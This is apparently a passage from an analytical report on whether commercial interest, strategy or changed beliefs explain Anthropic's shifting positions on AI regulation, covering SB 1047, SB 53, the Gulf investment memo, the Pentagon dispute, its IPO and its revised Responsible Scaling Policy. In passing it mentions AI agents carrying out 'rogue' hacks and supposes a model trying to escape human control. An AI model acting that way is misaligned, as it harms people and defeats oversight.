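The record probably doesn't contain twelve independent acts. It covers a few companies over about three years, and many of their decisions are connected. Amodei's essay against the moratorium, his defence of it in October 2025 and Anthropic's $20 million donation all followed from much the same policy, so counting them separately would overstate the evidence. The calculation also assumes that only one explanation is true. Someone who thinks Amodei had mixed motives would need to add a fourth explanation, which could predict opposition to the moratorium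 about as well as strategy or updating does.

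## How much of the record does commercial interest explain?

Commercial interest explains Anthropic's lobbying in 2024 and 2025 fairly well, but not the stricter rules it asked for in 2026. Critics who worry about the dangers of AI say the company softened its demands as it came to depend on investors and sales. David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI adviser, makes the opposite charge, that Anthropic promotes strict rules to hold back its competitors.

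### Samin's case against Anthropic

Mikhail Samin, the campaigner who accused Anthropic of weakening SB 1047, made the fullest case for commercial capture in a 2025 essay addressed to Anthropic's employees. He argued that they shouldn't trust their leaders unless the company's governance changed.

Samin's best argument is that Anthropic's leaders always had good-sounding reasons for changing their minds, but kept moving closer to OpenAI's positions. Someone who is honestly learning about a hard subject should sometimes become stricter and sometimes less strict.

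This test is reasonable, because nobody should be able to predict which way an honest person's views will move next. But it works well only if the changes are independent, and one new belief could have caused most of these. If Amodei had come to think that nobody yet knew which safety rules worked, he would have had the same reason to relax his position on SB 1047, the RAISE Act and the European code. Anthropic also departed from the pattern in 2026, when it asked for compulsory testing again.

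Samin admits that other AI companies behaved worse. He attributes Anthropic's better conduct to its need to look responsible to its own staff, many of whom care about AI risk. That is plausible, but the theory is hard to test because it explains both weakening one bill and endorsing another.

Samin's claims rest on very different kinds of evidence. He wrote that he had reviewed documents supporting some of the unpublished information and had left out names to protect his sources.

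| Samin's claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Amodei assured early investors that Anthropic would not push the frontier | One investor's deleted public remark, a writer's own account, and unnamed sources for a second investor |
| Leaders discouraged support for state laws until staff objected | Unnamed sources |
| Anthropic opposed cloud customer checks to serve Amazon | Its July 2024 letter for the opposition, Samin's inference for the motive |
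| It opposed compulsory safety plans in private meetings in Europe | Unnamed sources |
| Jack Clark misdescribed the RAISE Act | Clark's public posts |
| Clark pressed a congressman for federal preemption | Unnamed sources |
| Anthropic made some departing staff sign secret agreements not to criticise it | A former employee's signed statement and a co-founder's partial admission |
| It weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy without announcing every change | Published versions of the policy |

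The claim that Anthropic used secret non-disparagement agreements is among the best documented of these. The agreements barred former employees from criticising the company and from revealing that they had agreed to this. In July 2024, two months after similar agreements at OpenAI became public, co-founder Sam McCandlish said that Anthropic was removing the terms and that anyone who had signed was free to say so. He regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" on this point. Neel Nanda, who had signed one, replied that his had very explicitly forbidden him to mention it. The agreements did not concern AI regulation, but they are a reason to check the company's account of itself.

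### The assurances about the frontier

Samin's most serious charge about Anthropic's early years is that Amodei broke a promise to investors and prospective staff. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, publicly said the company had a policy of not advancing the frontier. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, who spoke to Amodei in October 2022, came away with a similar impression, that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for research but would release only second-best ones and wait for a competitor to go first. Samin says, without naming a source, that Nishad Singh, a former executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, understood the same thing.

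In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it said outperformed its peers on most common benchmarks. Some employees later told Samin, a critic, that holding back had never been an explicit commitment, only a priority at the time. Samin isn't sure that Gwern took it as a promise.

Several people left separate conversations with Amodei with the same impression, so he probably gave it to them. Nobody has produced a written promise, so he may have described a plan that his listeners took as a commitment. Either way, the company abandoned a restraint that some of its backers had relied on, without publicly explaining why. The commercial motive is obvious, since customers have little reason to buy a second-best model. But Amodei could also have decided that holding back was pointless once other companies were racing, and Samin has no direct evidence of which motive was decisive.

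### Amazon and the customer checks

Anthropic asked California's legislature to delete SB 1047's requirement that cloud providers check their customers. Samin argues that Anthropic was lobbying on behalf of Amazon, its investor and cloud supplier, because the requirement affected Amazon but hardly affected Anthropic.

Anthropic's letter documents the opposition, but Samin inferred the motive. The inference is reasonable because the request did little for Anthropic itself. Anthropic's August letter suggests another motive. In it, Anthropic complained that burdensome side provisions had created unnecessary opponents, and removing a duty that cloud companies disliked might have made the bill easier to pass. The legislature kept the checks, and Anthropic still told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. If Amazon's interests influenced the request, they didn't control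 Anthropic's final view of the bill.

### What the companies said in private

Samin reports that European policymakers and people at non-profits heard Anthropic's representatives oppose compulsory safety plans, using the same talking points as OpenAI's representatives. He adds that in May 2025 someone raised a concern to members of Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust that the company planned to coordinate with its rivals to weaken or kill the European code.

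Another critic heard from people in Washington and Brussels that Anthropic opposed regulation more firmly in private than in public. The critic asked them to state on the record what the company had said and at which meeting, but they declined. Earlier press reports also described AI companies recommending permissive or voluntary rules to congressional offices.

These reports deserve some weight because they agree, but they may not be independent, since a few officials could have spoken to several writers. Anthropic's private and public positions may also have been closer than they appear. By mid-2025 Amodei was publicly asking American lawmakers only for disclosure, so a lobbyist who opposed stricter rules in private would not have contradicted him. The reports would be much more damaging if they showed Anthropic opposing a rule in private while supporting it in public.

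### The Gulf memo

In a leaked Slack message from July 2025, Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. Kurko (2025), in *Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment*, called the plan an "ethical reversal". According to American Bazaar, Anthropic had turned down Saudi money before. Amodei had also argued that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world.

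Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, admitted that investment from the Middle East would probably enrich "dictators" and lead to accusations of hypocrisy. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes his justification that the region had at least $100 billion available, and that staying on the frontier would be "substantially harder" without access to that money.

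His most important admission, which Samin quotes, was that investors who might put money into later rounds could gain "some soft power", which would make their requests harder to resist. He worried that Anthropic might not get the largest possible sums without agreeing to some of those requests. He proposed to see how much it could raise without agreeing, probably still many billions, and then "hold firm if they ask".

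In the memo, Amodei conceded the main premise of the commercial capture argument. Anthropic believes its safety research needs the largest models, which require enormous amounts of capital, and investors can attach conditions to that capital. Some critics conclude that any company in this position will end up behaving like an ordinary business, whatever its founders intended. Amodei thought Anthropic's leaders could still refuse investors' conditions. The memo shows that he was willing to give up one stated principle to stay at the frontier, a goal that a strict testing law could also have threatened in 2025. It doesn't show that Gulf investors asked for anything, or that money had already changed the company's position on regulation.

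Anthropic's legal structure gives its founders some protection from shareholders. According to the company's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters through a special share, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the board. Ordinary shareholders therefore can't vote Amodei out on their own. But they can decline to buy more shares, and in the memo, Amodei was worried about raising the next round of funding.

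### The money beside the policy changes

If money drove Anthropic's policy positions, they should have weakened as the company had more to lose. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* gives the company's 2025 funding rounds, and The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* gives its 2026 valuation and some of its sales figures. The sales figures below are run rates, which scale up a short period's revenue to a full year.

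| Period | Sales and funding | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $61.5 billion | Asked for tighter chip controls |
| June and July 2025 | Sales of $4 billion a year; Gulf memo | Opposed the moratorium and proposed a disclosure law |
| September 2025 | Sales above $5 billion; raised $13 billion at $183 billion | Barred Chinese-owned customers and endorsed SB 53 |
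| November and December 2025 | Microsoft and Nvidia promised up to $15 billion | Urged senators to keep Nvidia's H200 chips out of China |
| January and February 2026 | Sales above $9 billion; another funding round | Gave $20 million to a group opposing bare preemption |
| May and June 2026 | Sales of $47 billion; raised $65 billion at $965 billion | Asked for compulsory outside testing |
| October 2026 | Published its share prospectus | Draft bill leaked; told Newsom that courts should be able to block risky models |
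| November 2026 | Raised $81.3 billion by listing its shares | Asked for government power to block training |

Anthropic asked California to weaken SB 1047 in July 2024, when its sales were probably below $1 billion a year. It asked for much stricter rules in June 2026, nine days after announcing that it had confidentially filed to list its shares (Anthropic, 2026). These dates don't fit the simple version of capture, in which a company resists regulation more as its business grows. But low sales in 2024 don't rule out capture then, because a small company that needs its next funding round may feel more pressure than a rich one.

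Nvidia's investment is a good test of whether investors controlled Anthropic's policy. Nvidia promised Anthropic up to $10 billion in November 2025, and a month later Anthropic's head of national security asked senators to block sales of Nvidia's chips to China. Anthropic's leaders evidently didn't think they had to adopt Nvidia's position, even on the issue Nvidia cared about most.

The evidence from the listing itself is more ambiguous. Shares began trading on 19 November 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the IPO had raised more money than any before it, and Constantin's *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (2026) reported that the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion. The weak draft bill leaked ten days before Anthropic published its prospectus, and Amodei's strictest proposals came eleven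 days after trading began. That order fits the explanation that Anthropic avoided alarming investors until it had raised their money.

But Amodei had already called for a slower pace in September. *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in late October that Anthropic had sent Newsom a letter saying California should be able to ask a court to block a seriously dangerous model. In 2024, Anthropic had called a similar power "a vector for overreach". The letter followed the angry reaction to the leaked bill, so it may have been partly damage control, but Anthropic still sent it three weeks before the listing.

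Anthropic's prospectus gives both sides some support. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic warned investors its positions could bring investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts. The company expected to continue its political advocacy anyway. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the company played down both the danger of AI and its willingness to pay for safety. On his reading, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it achieved recursive self-improvement, the process Amodei wanted to slow down.

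These positions are compatible if every company has to slow down together, but Anthropic then has a strong commercial reason not to slow down first. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company had committed to buy $895.4 billion of computing power by the third quarter of 2026. That is about 13 years of revenue at that quarter's pace of $17 billion. With commitments that large, the company can't easily afford to leave a finished model unsold.

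Asking for strict rules may also do little harm to a company's business if nobody expects them to pass. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. *Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations* (Nitzberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose sharply on the day Amodei published his November essay. Investors may have doubted that Congress would act, expected rules to help Anthropic, or bought for unrelated reasons. The rise is still some evidence that they did not see the essay as a serious threat to profits.

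### Positions that cost Anthropic money or favour

Anthropic lost revenue by banning Chinese-owned customers. It also lost political favour by opposing the moratorium, because this meant defying the White House while it wanted federal customers.

The dispute with the Pentagon was much riskier. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth $200 million. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the government refused to accept restrictions. In March 2026 Amodei confirmed that the department had formally labelled the company a supply-chain risk. He also apologised for the language of an internal memo about OpenAI (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*), but he did not give up the restrictions.

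The agreement was worth about 1 percent of Anthropic's sales at the start of 2026. The label was a bigger financial threat because it could drive away other customers. Anthropic said the government's action could jeopardise billions of dollars in revenue (Fortune, 2026). A federal appeals court upheld the label in September, and Anthropic asked for a rehearing.

Anthropic's sales grew about fivefold between January and May, so the dispute did not visibly damage the business overall. The company's stand may even have attracted customers and staff. But its leaders could not have known it would turn out this way when they refused the government's terms, and a company that cared only about revenue would probably have looked for a way to accept them. The refusal is the best evidence that Anthropic doesn't decide everything on commercial grounds. It is weaker evidence about safety regulation, because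 leaders could refuse to compromise on weapons and surveillance while letting investors influence their view of compulsory testing.

### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

Sacks made his accusation on X on 14 October 2025, while he was still at the White House. He was replying to Clark, who had published an essay saying he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) quotes Sacks as writing that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

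A week later, Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a major Democratic donor, called Anthropic "one of the good guys". Sacks replied that Anthropic's real agenda was to bring in "Woke AI" and other regulations through Democratic states.

In his reply, published on 21 October, Amodei wrote that harming start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic customers. SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Amodei also listed the company's work with the government, including an offer of Claude to federal agencies for $1, and praised Trump's AI Action Plan. In *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, 404 Media interpreted the statement as an attempt to calm investors. Its tone was conciliatory, but Amodei did not withdraw his support for SB 53.

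The argument about customers is weaker than it looks because it applies only to some start-ups. Most start-ups that buy Claude build products with it, and Anthropic benefits when they do well. But start-ups that train their own large models are competitors, and Anthropic could want to burden them while helping its customers. The revenue exemption is a much better answer because it protects small companies of both kinds.

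Sacks also exaggerated Anthropic's influence on the states. By October 2025 Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, criticised New York's bill through Clark, and spent much of 2024 trying to narrow SB 1047. States had proposed hundreds of AI bills that had little to do with frontier safety. SB 53's maximum penalty was $1 million, so it would have been of little use against any company large enough to fall under its main rules.

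### The argument returns in 2026

The investor Gavin Baker reopened the dispute in August 2026 on *All-In*, a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. He said people he trusted had told him that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the world's only private company. This is hearsay and proves little. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that Anthropic's communications chief called the claim "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks pointed out that Amodei himself had not directly denied it.

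Amodei wrote in a post on X that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies "while *advantaging* smaller competitors". He accepted that AI tends to concentrate power, but blamed the huge amounts of computing power that the best models need. He argued that regulation could limit the power of the companies that control those resources. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reported that Amodei supported a body like FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision.

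Sacks replied that any such agency would be a "DMV for AI", comparing it to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He said models would wait in line for approval while China faced no such constraint. Kahn answered that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite food safety rules, and that most people support licensing drivers.

The restaurant comparison shows that regulation doesn't have to destroy competition, but Sacks had a better case than in 2025 because Anthropic was now asking for compulsory outside evaluation. Part of the cost of an evaluation doesn't depend on a company's size. A developer with $600 million in sales might pay much the same as Anthropic, which Kahn reported was earning at a rate of $65 billion a year. The June framework still exempted very small companies, but it could burden a medium-sized rival more than it burdened Anthropic.

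A FINRA-like body might also let the industry supervise itself too gently. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, argued from the left that Trump was foolish to reject regulation but that the solution should not be left to Anthropic and OpenAI. Rules designed by large companies can be too weak to protect the public as well as too expensive for their rivals.

### Which acts fit which charge?

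Anthropic has lobbied against rules that would delay its products, as we would expect if money determined its positions. It has also asked for rules that it could afford and its rivals could not, as a company would if it were using regulation against them.

| Anthropic's act | Money softened its demands | It used rules against rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for compulsory tests in 2023 | Poor fit | Possible fit |
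| Asking to weaken SB 1047 in 2024 | Good fit | Poor fit |
| Clark's criticism of the RAISE Act in 2025 | Good fit | Poor fit |
| Opposing the moratorium in 2025 | Poor fit | Good fit |
| Endorsing SB 53 in 2025 | Good fit, since it cost Anthropic little | Weak fit, since it exempted small companies |
| Banning Chinese-owned customers in 2025 | Poor fit, since it lost revenue | Fits Chinese rivals only |
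| Refusing the Pentagon's terms in 2026 | Poor fit | No connection |
| Asking for outside testing in June 2026 | Poor fit | Partial fit |
| Drafting a weak federal bill in October 2026 | Good fit | Poor fit |

Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, contrasts Anthropic's public opposition to SB 1047 with its endorsement of the far weaker SB 53. That contrast supports the commercial capture explanation, although describing Anthropic's position as "opposition" omits its favourable letter about SB 1047 in August 2024. The contrast doesn't support Sacks's claim that Anthropic was trying to crush start-ups with regulation, because a company with that aim would have had no reason to prefer the weaker bill.

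Critics could combine the two charges and say that Anthropic wants rules light enough for itself but heavy enough to burden its rivals. This theory fits SB 53 well, since the law made less careful competitors publish safety plans, as Anthropic already did. It doesn't fit SB 1047. Anthropic told Newsom that some developers had no safety plan at all, so a duty to have a good one would have hurt them more than Anthropic. Yet Anthropic had asked California not to regulate what the plans contained. The theory also fits poorly with the November 2026 proposals, because a power to block the training of the most capable models would restrict Anthropic before most of its rivals.

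## Was the change strategy or a change of belief?

Amodei has given two explanations, neither about money. He says that he asked for the strongest rules that could pass, and that until 2026 nobody understood the risks well enough to write detailed rules. The first best fits 2025, when Anthropic settled for disclosure laws, and the second best fits 2024, when the company turned against detailed rules. He gives both reasons for the return to compulsory testing in 2026, and it isn't clear from the record how much each one mattered.

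If his beliefs changed, the change was about regulation, not the danger. Alexander (2026) points out in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that the leaders of AI companies were giving the same warnings before they had companies. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company ties. More than half of them saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power.

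### Amodei's account of SB 1047

Amodei explained his side at greatest length in a post on X on 7 December 2026, which 凤凰网 translated. He was replying to a critic, unnamed in the translation, who doubted that Anthropic would support strong laws. He thanked the critic for working on AI safeguards, said he thought they had the same goals, and went through the history from 2024.

He called SB 1047 a formative experience. He wrote that social media made the bill look likely to become law, but that Anthropic soon concluded the bill would almost certainly fail unless at least one large AI company was neutral or supportive. Anthropic, with about 500 employees, did not yet count as large, and the companies that did hated the bill far more than they hated ordinary legislation.

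Amodei therefore looked for a compromise. For several weeks he spent hours a day on the bill, asking other companies what worried them, reading informed sceptics such as the policy writer Dean Ball, and studying how laws had worked in other industries. He wrote several alternative designs, discussed them with the bill's author, and drafted most of the July letter himself. Anthropic also tried to persuade the rest of the industry to soften its opposition. He thinks this nearly worked, but the other companies found even the amended bill too strict, and he could not offer more concessions and still call the bill worth supporting. He then published the August letter, which he describes as cautiously supportive, and phoned Newsom to repeat its message.

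He says both sides attacked him for it. One investor made what he calls an extreme, mafia-style threat to get Anthropic to oppose the bill outright. The hostility of AI safety advocates surprised him more. He thinks they misread the politics and accidentally helped create a lasting coalition against regulation by pushing too strong a bill and making it too partisan on social media. Anthropic then spent most of 2025 and 2026 fighting that coalition.

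Anthropic had already raised this worry in the August 2024 letter, where it wrote that one of the worst things that could happen was for people to associate preventing AI catastrophes with "burdensome or illogical rules". Anton Leicht's *Anthropic Against Itself* also describes a "tech-right coalition" that formed to oppose SB 1047. But that coalition later fought much milder laws. The 2025 moratorium would have blocked even state laws that only required disclosure, so a gentler SB 1047 might not have prevented the opposition.

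Amodei's claim to have foreseen the bill's failure is harder to accept fully because he published it two years after the veto. His August letter is also odd for a strategist. Wiener had already made his main amendments, and the biggest remaining question was whether Newsom would sign. A leader who wanted the strongest available law had good reason to ask Newsom to sign, but Amodei wrote that he wasn't certain the benefits outweighed the costs. In June 2026 he wrote that he had had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047 because rules written too early can miss the real risks, which describes doubt about the bill itself. A company trying to avoid a fight with its investors might have written the same lukewarm letter, and Amodei's own account of the threat shows that this pressure existed.

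### Why settle for disclosure in 2025?

Strategy explains Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 more convincingly than a change of belief does, mainly because of what Anthropic had written to Newsom a year earlier. In that letter, it said any law on frontier AI should require openness about safety practices, create incentives to make those practices work, and cause as little collateral damage as possible. It warned that openness alone could let companies "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face only public disapproval. To prevent this, it suggested stronger liability, private regulators or insurance rules.

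SB 53 provides the openness that Anthropic wrote about in August 2024, but very little of the incentive. If Anthropic still believed in September 2025 what it had written then, it endorsed SB 53 because the bill could pass, not because it thought the bill was enough.

The letter also describes third-party auditors as a good way to regulate a fast-changing field. By that reasoning, immature science was not a reason to go without them. But when California's legislature removed the audits from SB 53, Anthropic did not ask for them to be restored.

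Amodei came close to saying this himself in June 2026. Measures such as transparency laws and export controls "are not enough", he wrote, "but they have felt like all that was possible". In October he went further, telling Nathan Calvin of Encode in a public exchange that Anthropic had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed, and that "we were not the limiting factor". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange.

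Asking for more in private than in public is what we would expect if the change was strategic. But in December Amodei also insisted that Anthropic had advocated in every setting exactly what it set out in its published frameworks and essays. The two statements can't both be quite right, because in September 2025 the company publicly praised SB 53 for avoiding prescriptive mandates. Anthropic could settle the matter by publishing its stronger draft.

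Amodei also says that SB 53 was only meant as a start. According to the December post, its passage let Anthropic push for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and the company played a key role in an Illinois law that he calls the strongest in the country. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* supports the Massachusetts part, reporting that the company was at odds with other large technology firms over a proposal there to make big developers hire independent evaluators every four months.

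Starting with a weaker law left a gap in coverage. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not apply to the hacking by OpenAI's agents, and that Wiener, who wrote both Californian bills, considered this a mistake. Newsom is more to blame for that than Anthropic, because he vetoed the stronger bill.

### What advocacy costs

Soon after SB 53 passed, Leicht doubted that Anthropic's support had decided either bill. The compromise on SB 1047 failed, and he suspected that SB 53 would have become law anyway. Amodei's account partly supports him, because if Wiener still needed a second large company to be neutral, Anthropic's endorsement was not enough.

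Leicht's larger argument is that open advocacy makes Anthropic less believable as a source of evidence. If AI contributes to a small disaster or nearly causes a large one, someone has to show that AI was responsible and how much worse the outcome could have been. A frontier developer is well placed to do this, because it can see how people use its models and normally has a commercial reason not to exaggerate their dangers. But once the company campaigns for regulation, its opponents assume that it selects the most frightening findings. It is then tempted to publish even more alarming ones to overcome the disbelief, and its opponents discount those too.

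Leicht thought the suspicion that Anthropic was exaggerating would be damaging whether or not it was fair, though he did not make that accusation himself. He advised the company to do less politics and concentrate on evidence it could supply better than anyone else.

Anthropic did the opposite. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, much as Leicht had expected. In June Amodei used Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview as the main evidence for a law Anthropic had proposed. Sacks had already accused the company of fear-mongering, but this distrust did not stop the warning from having an effect. By then a hostile administration had taken a step towards government testing, and Amodei found policymakers "unusually open" to action. Outsiders may be able to confirm a model's hacking ability fairly easily. Leicht's problem would be worse if a developer warned that its model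 had tried to escape human control, because the developer might hold most of the evidence.

Leicht also considered why Anthropic kept its distance from the Trump administration when its competitors did not. One possible strategic reason was that Anthropic expected voters to turn against AI by 2028 and wanted their approval. He thought this would be a poor plan for people who expect AI to transform the world within a few years, and he found it easier to believe that Anthropic was acting on principle.

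### A forecast that could have failed

The main evidence for a change of belief is one sentence in the August 2024 letter. Anthropic wrote that a prescriptive framework could make more sense once best practices were better established, "perhaps in as little as 2-3 years", as in mature industries such as aerospace and cars.

Amodei asked for binding rules 22 months later. He took aviation as his model and cited what Mythos Preview had revealed about cyberattacks.

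A reason stated in advance is strong evidence because it can later be used against the person who stated it. In 2024 Amodei didn't know what models would be able to do in 2026 or how much money Anthropic would be making. If the danger had appeared and the company had kept asking only for disclosure, critics could have quoted the letter against it. A company that was using "not yet" as an excuse would probably have kept saying it, particularly once it had tens of billions of dollars in sales to protect.

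That makes it hard to dismiss the caution of 2024 as an excuse. The forecast is less useful for telling belief from strategy, partly because it was vague. Anthropic wrote only that prescriptive rules "could" make more sense, "perhaps" that soon, so it could have waited until 2030 without contradicting itself.

The condition also changed. In 2024 Anthropic was waiting for best practices to mature, whereas in his June 2026 essay Amodei argued that the danger had become visible. People can see a danger clearly long before they know how to guard against it, and he did not say what researchers had learned about testing since 2024. His leading example was Anthropic's own model, not something a disclosure law had forced a competitor to reveal.

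An earlier statement also supports the view that the change was strategic. Leicht reports that around the time SB 53 passed, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described a plan to make frontier systems more transparent and then use the findings to ask for further policies. If that was the plan, the June 2026 request was its next stage, and Amodei didn't need to change his mind to make it.

### Did the rules really have to wait?

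Critics can object that Amodei asked for compulsory tests in July 2023, when by his own account the science of testing was still in its infancy. But he wanted them in place by 2025 or 2026, which makes the contradiction smaller. The August 2024 letter moved the earliest date for prescriptive rules to 2026 or 2027, and in June 2026 he said the time had come. On this reading, his estimate slipped by about a year, a much smaller change than giving up on testing.

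He also had a new reason for caution. Anthropic adopted its first Responsible Scaling Policy two months after the testimony, and in July 2024 it told California's legislature that its leaders had found many ambiguities when they first applied the policy to a product. This is consistent with a sincere change of mind, because a specific experience came between the old position and the new one, and there is a record of it from the time.

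Doubts about the science do not explain why Amodei asked Congress only for disclosure in 2025, one of the two years he had named. Amodei himself said Congress can take several years to act, so someone who expected prescriptive rules to make sense in 2026 or 2027 should have wanted legislators to start on them at once. Such doubts are a reason to delay a testing requirement, but not to stop mentioning it. He could have proposed tests with a later starting date, as the early version of SB 53 did with its audits.

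A further objection rests on Amodei's statement in June 2026 that the "early actions" policymakers were beginning to take were "at least a year out of step" with AI's progress. He did not criticise Anthropic's own advice. But if governments should have acted a year sooner, they should have acted in June 2025, when he asked Congress for a disclosure standard in *The New York Times*.

Either that advice was too weak, or he was asking for less than he thought necessary because he couldn't get more. Surprise at how fast the models improved would be a poor excuse, because he had forecast in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027.

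### The promise to pause

The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is a good comparison because Anthropic can change it without legislative approval, so which bills could pass in Sacramento or Washington can't directly explain the company's voluntary commitments.

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists revisions in October 2024, March 2025 and May 2025. Mikhail Samin alleges that Anthropic did not announce every change that weakened the policy in that period. Anthropic announced version 3.0, which made the largest change, on the day it took effect, 24 February 2026.

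PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reported that version 3.0 dropped the promise to pause. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic also turned some future safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. One was RAND Security Level 4, a demanding standard of protection against government hackers. Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. It added regular reports on overall risk and a published roadmap of safety goals, and the new policy has a section on review by outsiders.

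Anthropic argued that some of its old commitments made sense only if other companies matched them. If it kept them alone, it might fall behind, which it thought would be bad for safety. In a statement to Business Insider that Firstpost quoted, it also blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought the change amounted to breaking a commitment. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* defends the change. Its author, who had a say in the original design, wanted people to judge each revision on its merits without presuming that any change was bad. They would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version if revising it was going to be so hard.

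A commenter on the LessWrong forum replied under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's employees had never said the commitment depended on what other companies did, only that they might revise the policy as they learned what worked. If the promise was conditional, Anthropic could have written the condition into it.

The commenter is right about the history. The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen it only in extreme emergencies. Ordinary competition was not an extreme emergency, and Anthropic had expected it, since its founding essay warned about races between companies. The August 2024 forecast counts in Amodei's favor because he gave his reason beforehand. By the same standard, the end of the pause promise counts against him, because Anthropic gave its reason only when it no longer wanted to be bound.

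The complaint about missing regulation is also awkward, because in 2025 Anthropic had not asked American lawmakers for anything that would have made a competitor pause. Less than four months after version 3.0, Amodei did propose that governments be able to block dangerous releases. That order makes sense if Anthropic's leaders had concluded that one company's promise achieves little and that only a law can restrain every company. If they had only wanted to escape a burdensome promise, they would have had less reason to propose such a law.

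In October Calvin listed version 3.0 among nine reasons to doubt Anthropic. He also objected that its "frontier compliance framework", evidently written to meet laws such as SB 53, contained nothing binding about the use of models inside the company. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei defended both as necessary for flexibility. Amodei added that Anthropic influences the rest of the industry far more when it is at the frontier, which he called "one lesson I've learned repeatedly".

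He may well have learned this lesson. It is also a convenient belief, because it frees Anthropic to sell its best models as soon as they are ready, and convenient beliefs are among the hardest to test. His later conduct only partly fits it. In November 2026 he delayed a training run by at least six weeks without waiting for anyone to match him, so he evidently still saw some value in acting alone, at least when it required only a modest sacrifice.

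### Matching the explanations to the changes

| Change | Better explanation | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Turning against detailed rules, July 2024 | Belief | Anthropic had just struggled to apply its own policy, and reported this at the time |
| Lukewarm letter to Newsom, August 2024 | Belief | Amodei expressed doubt when a strategist would have asked for a signature |
| Settling for disclosure, 2025 | Strategy | Anthropic had written that disclosure alone was too weak |
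| Dropping the pause promise, February 2026 | Belief or money | No legislature had to agree, and the reason was new |
| Asking for compulsory tests, June 2026 | Either | New evidence and a political opening came together |
| Weak draft bill, October 2026 | Neither | It fell short of Anthropic's own June proposals while Congress was unusually receptive |
| Asking for power to block training, November 2026 | Belief | Amodei asked for more than seemed likely to pass |

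The October draft is the hardest evidence to reconcile with Amodei's account of himself. Hashim wrote that the political window felt "wide open" when the draft leaked, so a leader seeking the strongest possible law had no need to start with such a weak proposal. Anthropic's Anthony Cimino said at the time, in the statement Mowshowitz reproduced, that the ideas about pacing were too new to put into legal language. That explains what the draft left out, but not why the parts it included were so weak.

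Strategy and belief are hardest to separate in June 2026. In the December post, Amodei attributed the change to both the progress of AI and the changed political environment. These were linked, because Mythos Preview both gave him new evidence and alarmed politicians.

Amodei's November proposals are a better, though imperfect, test of whether strategy or belief drove the change. Terry found little enthusiasm for them outside Anthropic, so political convenience is a poor explanation. Amodei had also warned in June that stronger measures might become necessary "perhaps relatively soon" if the most powerful systems came to look less like aircraft and more like nuclear materials.

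At least one observer without an AI company to protect moved in the same direction. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) endorsed SB 27, a California bill published on 7 December that would limit the computing power companies use for AI research and make them wait before using new models in it. He wrote that a year earlier he would not have endorsed such a bill, because he would have feared that the state would implement it badly or too aggressively, but that the situation was now too urgent. This is modest evidence that events in 2026 could change an honest person's mind. But he also mixed the two kinds of reason, noting that the bill would have been politically unthinkable a year before.

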